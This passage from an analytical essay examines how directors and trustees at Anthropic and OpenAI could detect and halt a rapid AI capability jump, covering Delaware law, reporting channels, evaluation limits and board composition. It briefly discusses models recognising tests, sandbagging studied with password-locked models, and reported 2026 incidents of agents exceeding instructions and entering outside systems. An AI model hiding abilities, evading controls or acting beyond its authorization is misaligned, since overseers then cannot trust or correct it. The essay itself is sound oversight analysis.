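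The word "already" is harder to defend. By the post's definition, AI is self-improving only if it makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence, gets better at making further changes, and does so with limited human control. In late 2026 people still supervised the research that Claude led at Anthropic and directed much of the work at OpenAI, so defense lawyers could argue that human control was not yet limited. A safer claim is that directors' exposure grows as human control declines.

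If the post is right about the law, the duty still does little to ensure that directors get information quickly. Courts generally let a board choose any reasonable reporting system. A quarterly risk report would probably qualify, even if the company had twice replaced the model it described.

The bad-faith standard may also discourage blunt warnings. According to Stanford Law School, shareholders have the strongest case when directors went ahead without demanding controls after someone specifically told them of a danger. A cautious lawyer could conclude that directors are safer with a bland report than a frank one, although no report at all would be worse for them than either.

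Liability also comes after the harm. The court ruled on the Boeing complaint two and a half years after the second crash, and any damages in such a suit go to the company, not the victims. The threat of a suit can persuade directors to set up a reporting system beforehand. But if a takeoff went badly enough, there might be no company left to compensate and no one able to sue.

### When the chief executive has an AI adviser

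Boards advise chief executives as well as monitor them, and a chief executive who wants good advice has to reveal the problem. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026), Ferreira and Li analyze what happens to this exchange when AI can also give advice.

In their model, a chief executive finds a business problem and tries to solve it. If the attempt fails, the chief executive can ask the board for help, ask an AI system privately or say nothing. The board gives better advice than the AI, but asking reveals the failure, and an independent board may respond by finding a new chief executive. Under these assumptions the chief executive asks the board only if

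(chance the board solves it) × bonus + (1 − chance of dismissal) × value of the job

is at least as large as

(chance the AI solves it) × bonus + value of the job.

Rearranging this gives the highest chance of dismissal at which the chief executive will still be candid:

chance of dismissal ≤ (chance the board solves it − chance the AI solves it) × bonus ÷ value of the job.

The better the AI, the less risk of dismissal a chief executive will accept in return for the board's help. Shareholders who want the chief executive to keep reporting problems must therefore choose a friendlier board, one less likely to dismiss a chief executive who admits to a failure. In the sample values that Ferreira and Li use for their charts, the board solves 60 percent of the problems brought to it, and without AI the best board has a 50 percent chance of dismissing a chief executive who asks for help. If an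 AI can solve 10 percent of the problems that defeat the chief executive, that chance falls to about 38 percent under their formula. The chief executive keeps talking to the board, but only because shareholders have made it less independent. The AI has this effect by being available, even if the chief executive never uses it.

Giving the directors AI as well partly offsets this effect. If it raises the board's own success rate from 60 to 70 percent in the same example, the chance of dismissal rises back to about 45 percent, still below the original 50. Ferreira and Li show that the board can become more independent only if AI improves its advice considerably more than it helps the chief executive.

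The model also includes AI that helps directors discover problems for themselves. This changes nothing in the model, because shareholders have already chosen a board friendly enough for the chief executive to confide in. That result should not count for much at a real company where the chief executive is withholding information, because directors there would learn something new from an independent source.

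This is theory, without data, and the bad news in the model is the chief executive's own failure. A capability jump is closer to good news for the chief executive, who might hide it for fear that the directors would stop the work. The same logic applies if the chief executive would lose enough by being stopped. The quality of the AI changes most in a takeoff. Once its advice is as good as the board's, the chief executive in the model has no reason to consult the directors. This could happen early at a frontier developer, since the chief executive may have an AI model that the directors have never used.

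### Getting information past management

**Notice to trustees.** Anthropic's trustees can also ask questions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust was created partly to hold directors accountable at key junctures, when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees can do that only if they know such a juncture has arrived.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's charter gives the trust advance notice of certain important board actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter as it stood shortly before the stock market listing, gives two examples. Anthropic must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model and before a majority of its shares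 changes hands.

Neither description mentions launching a model or using one for AI research. Notice of the board's actions also cannot help if the board itself has not heard the news.

The trustees' right to request information is broader. Morley and colleagues write that they can ask for anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though this right is most useful to trustees who already suspect something. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The exception for disproportionate effort is sensible in normal times, but management could invoke it more often in a takeoff, when every senior researcher is busy. Outsiders have had little chance to check the exact wording, since the trust's governing terms were still undisclosed in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's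 *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

A reporting line that bypasses the chief executive does not require anyone to suspect a problem first. Stix and colleagues propose that the technical team test each advanced model before staff begin using it, then send a written report to the oversight body, which would decide whether internal use may start and who gets access. This would give internal deployment a fixed date, which it otherwise lacks. Afterward, the body could review usage daily, demand updates from the team and call in outside experts.

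The body Stix and colleagues have in mind would consist of outside experts or, for the most dangerous systems, government officials, rather than the company's directors. They acknowledge that its strength would depend on how well it was protected from being dissolved or overruled. A company could get much of the benefit more easily by having the technical team send the same report, on the same day and without edits by management, to its non-executive directors. These directors might struggle to interpret the report, but they would at least know that there was something to look into.

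Delaware law gives officers some support for taking warnings to the board. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have their own duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility, which includes reporting serious warnings to the board. Stanford Law School argues that this duty would apply to a chief technology officer who designed a self-improving system. Such officers could cite it if a chief executive told them to keep quiet. It would be less useful to the researchers who first see a jump in capabilities, because most of them are not officers.

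**Whistleblower protection.** OpenAI's exit agreements show how a company can silence people who might warn its board, even without intending to hide anything from the board. Hetzner describes a clause under which departing employees who criticized the company would lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave up his equity so he could speak freely. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it.

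California's SB 53 now protects employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share what comes through it with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is one of the few rules that require anyone to give directors safety information, and it means they need not rely on the chief executive to pass reports on. But a warning sent the day after one quarterly summary could legally take about 13 weeks to reach them.

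**State reporting.** SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that simply became much better at AI research would not normally count. The periodic summaries of risks from internal use are more likely to cover it. Both the reports and the summaries go to the state, so directors benefit only if they ask for copies, which the board could do with one resolution.

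The 2026 incidents in which models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests tested all these channels on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed four of the incidents between late July and early September. It is unclear whether its directors, or those of the other companies involved, were told promptly. Companies could show this by publishing the dates when an employee first noticed each intrusion, when the chief executive learned of it and when the board did. The gaps between those dates would be better evidence than an organization chart of how long news of a capability jump would take to reach directors.

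## Whether directors can judge what they are told

Even if a warning reaches the directors on the day the safety team writes it, they still have to work out what it means, and most of them have never trained a model. The team might report that a new model solved 13 of 20 long research tasks, up from 10 for its predecessor, and that testers saw no misbehavior. A director could take this for a modest improvement, a fluke or the start of a capability jump, and would need to know a fair amount about testing to choose between them.

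### What a director would need to understand

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Long research tasks are expensive to write and grade, so the sets are often small, which makes the scores noisy. If a model solves 10 of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be between 30 and 70 percent, so an improvement from 10 to 13 might be due to chance alone.

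The score is also better read as a minimum, because the same model might do better with other tools, more time or clearer instructions. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it said it had worked quickly with simple tools and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. A model that fails a test could therefore pass it a month later without any new training. A test also stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, and tests favor work that is easy to grade over work that is hard to grade, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

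Models may also behave differently when tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so directors should assume that a current model can often recognize a test. If so, a report that a model did not misbehave in testing is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

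A model that hides what it can do is harder to catch, but testers have some defenses. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. A model that hid its ability for its own reasons, rather than because researchers had trained it to, might resist more. A director who knows this can still ask whether the safety team tried such training before it reported a low score.

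The extent of automation is confusing for a different reason. Accurate figures for AI's share of the research, how much code staff merge and how fast models improve can support different conclusions about it. Directors might learn more by asking for a list of the research tasks that still need a person, with the date when each of the other tasks stopped needing one.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

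Anthropic's board has seven seats, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees.

| Seat | Holder | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Director, chief executive | Dario Amodei | AI researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| Director, chair of the board | Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic, formerly at OpenAI |
| Director | Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital |
| Lead independent director | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, its chief executive for over 25 years |
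| Director, safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan | Physician, chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Director, safety and risk committee | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, former deputy White House chief of staff |
| Director | Vacant in early October 2026 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, resigned in May |
| Trustee, chair of the trust | Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
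| Trustee | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Trustee | Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Trustee | Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist |
| Trustee | Vacant in late October 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August |

The only director who has made a career in AI research is the chief executive, whom the others are supposed to oversee. Kreps at least came from software engineering. In October, loops complained that the trust should fill his seat without further delay.

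KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the two members of the safety and risk committee as Narasimhan and Liddell. Both come from industries with strict habits about evidence. Narasimhan worked in the drug industry, where companies test products in stages, often with an independent committee that can see the data early and recommend stopping a trial. Liddell was a finance chief, a job that involves years of answering auditors. Both should therefore be quick to notice if the people who built a model were also the only ones grading it, but neither has the background to tell from a test log whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

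The trust has a similar gap. Anthropic told investors that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine covers national security. Anthropic cites his work at the National Security Council and the State Department and his four years on the Defense Policy Board. Bernanke covers public policy and Shah covers social enterprise, but none of the listed trustees has made a career in AI safety.

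Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist on Anthropic's oversight trust, comes closest to having the background to judge a capability evaluation. He is used to weighing strange results from complicated instruments, which is a good part of what such an evaluation requires. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, he helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had also just stepped down as adviser on generative AI to Harvard's largest faculty, where he helped secure access to models including Anthropic's.

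The trust once had members with more specialized knowledge. Its first trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND. Both had left by the spring of 2024.

According to Anthropic, sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Management therefore has some say over who will oversee it. Cuéllar gave up his trusteeship to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

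### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has put more technical knowledge into its safety committee. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI safety and on making models robust. According to OpenAI, the committee's members included Sam Altman, whose decisions it was reviewing, when Kolter joined in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee the following month.

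The members who remained with Kolter were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The committee still had four members in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) noted that all but Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board. Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee now has five members if nobody has left.

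Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later tested frontier models for the US government. He keeps a government post as a senior technical adviser, but the OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The committee presumably gains his experience but no informal contact with the government's testers.

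Explaining why he became a director at OpenAI, Christiano wrote that rapid acceleration could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He added that joining neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior and results they can verify.

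Christiano expects AI research to be fully automated in several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of that point, AI could make more algorithmic progress than researchers have made in the nearly ten years since they invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If software accounts for about half of ordinary progress, as Forethought assumes, overall AI progress would then be roughly nine or ten times as fast as it has been recently, which is toward the fast end of published forecasts.

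The other part concerns how developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. Christiano worries that this could teach agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and he sees recent incidents as evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and failure more harmful. He expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better methods, and that most people could then die.

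He puts the risk of losing control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. That implies about 6 percent in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He says the numbers are his subjective belief and do not come from a model. Their main value to the committee may be that one member has already decided a jump is plausible. A director without that background might spend the first week deciding whether to believe the report.

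### Specialists or generalists

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The trustees' careers support this view. They have run large institutions, and several have handled crises, but a researcher would have to explain to them what sandbagging is before discussing whether a model was doing it.

Anthropic defends its choices by pointing to judgment and independence. Shah praised Bernanke for guiding the country through a financial crisis, and Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence against the prevailing wisdom of his field. This reflects a reasonable view of a director's job. A generalist can ask how many tasks were in the test, who graded them, and what result would have made management stop. That may be enough if good staff check the answers, but without them a director has no way to tell whether a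 fluent answer is sound.

Relying on specialists also has a drawback, because the field is small and its members share assumptions, former employers and friends. Christiano used to work for the company he now oversees and helped invent one of its main training methods. METR, the obvious place for his committee to seek a second opinion, began as a team inside the center he founded. These ties don't seem to have made him complacent, and his published view of OpenAI is harsher than most outsiders'. But shared assumptions can also lead to false alarms, since a committee whose members all expect an intelligence explosion might see one in a noisy test result.

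### Expert directors at banks before 2008

Banking offers some evidence on whether expertise helps. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank directors had to rely mostly on management's reports to judge complex securities that few people outside the trading desks understood.

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Banks whose boards had less experience in finance tended to lose more in the crisis. The difference was especially large between private banks and state-owned ones, whose board members had less experience in finance and management.

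In the United States the pattern was nearly the opposite. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, examined the independent directors of bank holding companies. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, then performed clearly worse once it began. The experts seem to have backed risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. The data did not support the idea that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would not challenge them.

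Both studies measure correlations and cover different kinds of bank, so they may not conflict. German state banks often had politicians on their boards, and a board with very little knowledge of finance probably gains a lot from adding some. American boards started with more knowledge, and their experts used it in the shareholders' interest. If this reading is right, expertise helps directors achieve their aims, and whether it makes a company safer depends on what those aims are.

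That makes a technical director with a large shareholding a doubtful safeguard at an AI company. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that because many OpenAI Foundation directors also sit on the commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so they have the independence that the American bank experts may have lacked. But their knowledge of the business is closer to that of the German state banks' directors.

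Bernanke's record supports both sides. He told Congress in March 2007 that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained, and many of the best-informed people in finance agreed. After that view turned out to be wrong, he led the Federal Reserve's response. But the response took place over many months, and a board facing a capability jump might not have that long to correct a first impression.

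### Outside evaluators and independent staff

A board that lacks technical knowledge can rely on people who have it, and the evidence from banking is more encouraging here. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's standing. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. But better-run banks may also have been more likely to hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not explain all of the difference.

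At an AI company, the equivalent would be a few researchers who work for the safety committee or the trust, with access to internal models and pay that management does not control. As full-time employees, they could also spend every day watching what a model does. Narasimhan, Shah and Fontaine can't do that because they each run another organization, and neither can Kolter and Stubbs, who are professors.

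Outside evaluators are more independent of management, but they start out knowing less about the facts. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At three years of progress per year, a company would make nearly eight more months of progress during a review of that length, and at ten years per year, about two years. The review covered a harder question than whether one model's capabilities had jumped, so 11 weeks is a pessimistic estimate for answering that question. Some of the delay in any review also comes from contracts, security checks and access to data, which a company can arrange beforehand. Anthropic appears willing to do some of this. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

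Embedded evaluators or the board's own staff could probably rerun a prepared set of tests within a few days of getting a new model. They could confirm that the scores were real, try extra training to bring out hidden abilities, and compare the model with its predecessor on work from the company's own projects. They would not have time to search thoroughly for abilities that nobody had thought to test. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models to days, after allowing six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

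Fast reports are therefore much better evidence of danger than of safety. If the evaluators find after three days that a model can do most of a research team's work, the directors know enough to consider limiting its use. If the evaluators find nothing, the directors know only that the model passed the tests available at the time.

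## How quickly a board can meet and decide

Directors who believe a warning still have to turn it into an order that management must obey. Under Delaware law they can do this within a day, and sometimes within an hour. They will probably need far longer to agree that there is a problem and decide what to do.

### Delaware's rules on meetings and votes

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets no notice period for board meetings, according to the law firm DLA Piper, though a company's bylaws usually require a day or two for special meetings, which are those outside the board's regular schedule. Directors don't have to travel, because the law counts them as present by phone or video if everyone can hear everyone else.

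By default, a quorum is a majority of all board seats, including vacant ones. A seven-seat board therefore needs four directors present even if some seats are empty, and three of those four can bind the company.

Vacant seats can also change the outcome of a vote. According to loops, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, its charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. With one of the seven seats empty, he would have decided a three-to-three vote on halting a project. The other directors could have argued that he had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own project, but that argument would have taken time too.

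A board can act without meeting if every director consents in writing, and an email is enough. This is a poor way to overrule management, because a chief executive who sits on the board can block the decision by not signing. It works better for a committee without executives. Committees are also easier to convene quickly, because their quorum depends on the members then serving, not on the number of seats, and the board can name alternates for absent members. A committee can't change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for shareholders, such as most mergers, but neither restriction would stop it from halting a training run.

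Directors can sign a consent up to 60 days early and have it take effect when a particular event occurs. Someone who has not yet joined the board can also sign, as long as they are a director when the consent takes effect. Anyone who signs can revoke their consent until then.

Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, a board can dismiss the chief executive and appoint a successor at the same meeting. But only shareholders can remove a director, so a dismissed chief executive who has a board seat could attend the next meeting and vote to reverse the decision.

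Shareholders can act almost as quickly as directors if few people hold the votes. Under the Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2019), those with enough votes can act by signing a document, without a meeting or advance notice, unless the charter forbids it. In October 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust held its power to elect directors through a single Class T share, so one document could have replaced several directors at once. If the votes are spread among many shareholders, they may have to wait for an annual meeting. If the company fails to hold one, the Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery order it, but not until 30 days after the planned date or, if there was no planned date, 13 months after the last meeting.

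The trust would need to elect new directors at the same moment it removed the old ones, or the board could be left without a quorum. In one Delaware case, a man named Farley, the last director left on a three-seat board, gave himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held that he could do neither, because one director was not a quorum and he could not avoid that requirement by signing a written consent alone. In early October 2026, Anthropic's board had three directors chosen by the trust, three others and one vacancy. If the trust had removed its three directors before choosing successors, the remaining three would have been one short of a quorum. Management would have kept running the company, but the board could not have given any orders.

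Removing directors could also become harder. According to KSL, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting stock no longer exists. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, so how quickly the trust could remove directors would then depend on the charter.

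### How often the relevant bodies meet

The Financial Times has reported that Anthropic's trustees confer weekly and see the company's leaders as often as every two weeks. If so, the trustees would discuss a warning sent on a random day within three or four days on average, even if nobody treated it as urgent. However, they cannot halt a project themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors to do it or replace them.

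The work of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is tied to the company's launches. According to OpenAI, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a launch until their concerns are addressed. In 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so the committee should have had reason to meet at least every few months. A model used only inside the company would not give it the same reason to meet.

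Ordinary boards have been meeting less often. Korn Ferry found that 14 percent of S&P 500 boards met ten or more times in the latest year it examined, down from 22 percent in 2020. In its survey of 250 chief executives and directors, 43 percent said their boards still met the chief executive quarterly, as they had in calmer times. Extra meetings usually follow an obvious event, such as a war, a merger, an investigation or the chief executive's sudden departure.

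In difficult periods, boards tend to give most of the work to a special committee instead of scheduling many more full meetings, and this is probably the better model for a frontier developer. Michelle Lowry, a finance professor interviewed by Korn Ferry, warns that directors who meet too often may stop caring whether they miss a meeting.

### Two bank failures

The sale of Bear Stearns shows how fast a board can move. The investment bank had about $18 billion in cash and similar reserves on Monday, March 10, 2008, and about $2 billion by Thursday evening. On Friday it survived on an emergency loan backed by the Federal Reserve. That night officials told its chief executive that the loan would not last beyond the weekend and that he needed a deal before markets opened in Asia. On Sunday the directors, advised by the investment bank Lazard, approved a sale to JPMorgan Chase for $2 a share,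 down from about $30 at Friday's close.

Bear Stearns's board went from an emergency to a binding agreement in three days, but the haste led to mistakes. JPMorgan discovered that a badly drafted guarantee could leave it responsible for Bear Stearns's trades even if shareholders rejected the sale. Eight days after the agreement, JPMorgan raised its offer to $10 a share, partly to fix this.

The directors also had much longer than those three days to act. Two of the bank's hedge funds had collapsed in the summer of 2007, and in December the bank reported the first quarterly loss in its history. The board replaced the chief executive in January but did not raise enough capital for the bank to survive a panic. The response took about nine months, measured from the collapse of the funds.

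Silicon Valley Bank's directors ran out of time in less than two days. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on Friday morning.

This board, too, had been in trouble for much longer than a weekend. In April 2022, when the bank's model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, management changed the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review of the failure that directors did not get adequate information from management or hold it accountable. By the time the danger showed in the bank's cash balance, the board could do little about it.

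### What made the bankers fast

Several things helped the directors of Bear Stearns decide quickly. They could see clearly from the bank's cash balance that they had a problem. Professional advisers could value the company and draft an agreement overnight. A buyer was ready, and management wanted the deal. The government had set a deadline and the main alternative was bankruptcy, so delay was plainly the worst choice.

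A capability jump inside an AI company would offer few of the conditions that help a board sell a company in a weekend. The first sign might be a few test results that could be due to chance. Lawyers and bankers know how to handle a quick sale, but few advisers have helped a board restrict an AI model that the company's own researchers were using. Outsiders could not see the danger, so they would not set a deadline. Waiting would also look attractive, because the new model might be putting the company ahead of its competitors. Directors who wanted to act would probably have to do so against management's wishes.

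AI companies have stopped quickly when the evidence was more public. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. It then paused training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The following week, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

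It is unclear whether OpenAI's board or its safety committee took part in either decision. Sam Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown at the time, so the pause shows how fast a company can stop when its chief executive is willing. The pause is much weaker evidence about what directors could do against his wishes. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because the researchers' concerns led to it before the public had used the model.

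Governments have also pushed companies to act quickly. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). In the same month Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during a dispute with the administration over cybersecurity (杨, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, a Chinese financial news report). A government request gives directors a clear event to respond to, much as the Federal Reserve's deadline did in 2008. But both cases concerned models that the public or customers could already use or soon would. Officials would be less likely to step in over a model that was only speeding up research inside the company.

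### Three illustrative timelines

The table gives the estimated time, in days, from a first warning to a binding order by three routes. All the durations are assumptions. In each route, the safety team sends a written warning directly to the committee, board or trust, which avoids the usual delays in passing it up through management.

| Step | Standing committee halts a release | Full board holds a special meeting | Trust replaces directors, who then vote |
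|---|---|---|---|
| Read the warning and assemble the group | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Check the evidence | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Agree on what it means and what to do | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Find and vet new directors | – | – | 21 |
| Brief the new directors and let them decide | – | – | 7 |
| Vote and issue the order | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 53 |

A committee that already reviews safety evaluations would know whom to call and what to ask. Checking the evidence in three days would require evaluators to have their tests ready and access to the model. However, the committee's order might cover only the model's release, not its internal use.

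On the full board, more people have to read the warning, and some will know little about AI. Management will want to respond, and the directors may reasonably want to hear its response. The estimate allows a week for the directors to disagree at one meeting, ask for more information and meet again. The bylaws' notice period can run while evaluators check the evidence, so it adds no time.

Anthropic's trustees would probably ask the existing directors to act before removing them, so the estimate allows two weeks for agreement. Allowing three weeks to find new directors is optimistic given Anthropic's recent record. Jay Kreps's board seat was still empty more than four months after he left, and a vacancy on the trust from August was still open on October 21, according to Kahn. Trustees would hurry in an emergency, but they would be asking people to join a board during a fight with management.

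An earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave the trust five days' advance notice of a majority share transfer. That might be enough time for trustees to object, or to elect directors they had already chosen, but not to start a search. If the trust kept a list of vetted candidates willing to serve at short notice, the third timeline would fall from 53 days to about 32.

At three years of progress per year, the company would make about three weeks of progress during the committee's timeline, six weeks during the board's and five months during the trust's.

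Voting and issuing the order take one of the committee's seven days, one of the board's 15 and two of the trust's 53, so making these steps instant would barely help. Getting the warning to the right people sooner could save much more, because a warning might take nine and a half weeks to reach directors through ordinary channels, which is longer than any of the three timelines.

Disagreement could easily make all three longer. A director can reasonably ask for another round of tests when the results are noisy, and each extra round would add five days to the full board's timeline, five times as long as the vote.

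## Who has the legal power to overrule management

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have the legal authority to overrule management on nearly everything their companies do, including training runs and internal deployment. Both companies also have a second body with a public mission, in case the board is unwilling to act. OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a model's release itself, while Anthropic's trust can't halt anything directly but chooses most of the board's members.

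### The OpenAI Foundation's control

OpenAI's business used to be a limited liability company under its nonprofit. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for not objecting. California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end without the other's consent.

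The Foundation controls the commercial company through a class of shares called Class N. As long as it keeps them, nobody else can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

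It is less clear whether anyone besides the Foundation could remove a director. According to State AG Report, Delaware's conditions give the Foundation exclusive authority to appoint and remove directors, but in California's memorandum the word "sole" applies only to appointing them. The difference may not matter much, since the Foundation could reappoint any director someone else removed.

These rules make it hard for investors to take control from the Foundation. The Foundation's directors decide how to use that control, and they have a financial reason to protect the company's revenue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If holding back a model lowered the company's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion.

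OpenAI's charter is meant to keep this conflict out of safety decisions. On safety and security matters, directors of the commercial company may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule covers members of the Safety and Security Committee. It is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, but it doesn't require caution, because a director who sincerely believed that humanity was better off with OpenAI in the lead could vote to keep going and still comply.

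The Foundation's power to replace the commercial board would be a stronger check if different people sat on the two boards. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the commercial board. Sam Altman sat on both. OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, but the two people it added in July joined both boards. Paul Christiano's appointment later in September seems to fulfill the promise, though Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

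Two directors are still a small minority, so if the commercial board refused to pause a project, the Foundation could replace that board only if some of the directors who had refused changed their minds. The overlap is less of a problem when most of the directors want to act, because they can order the pause as the commercial board without using the Foundation's special powers.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can halt

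The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its clearest power is over releases. It can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This matters because the thresholds can be outdated or wrong, and management can't overcome the committee's objection by showing that the model met them.

Under OpenAI's deal with California, a nonprofit with a minority stake oversees the company. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett called this arrangement unusual and said the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role" (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)).

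The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback. This is better evidence than most boards can offer, but he did not specify when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what prompted them. A company that accepts a short launch delay might still resist an order to stop using its best model for research.

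The committee may be able to give such an order, depending on how one reads the memorandum. It gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". Development would ordinarily include training, and deployment could include internal use. Under the memorandum, the committee is also to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If assigning a new model to AI research counts as one of those actions, the committee could refuse to approve it.

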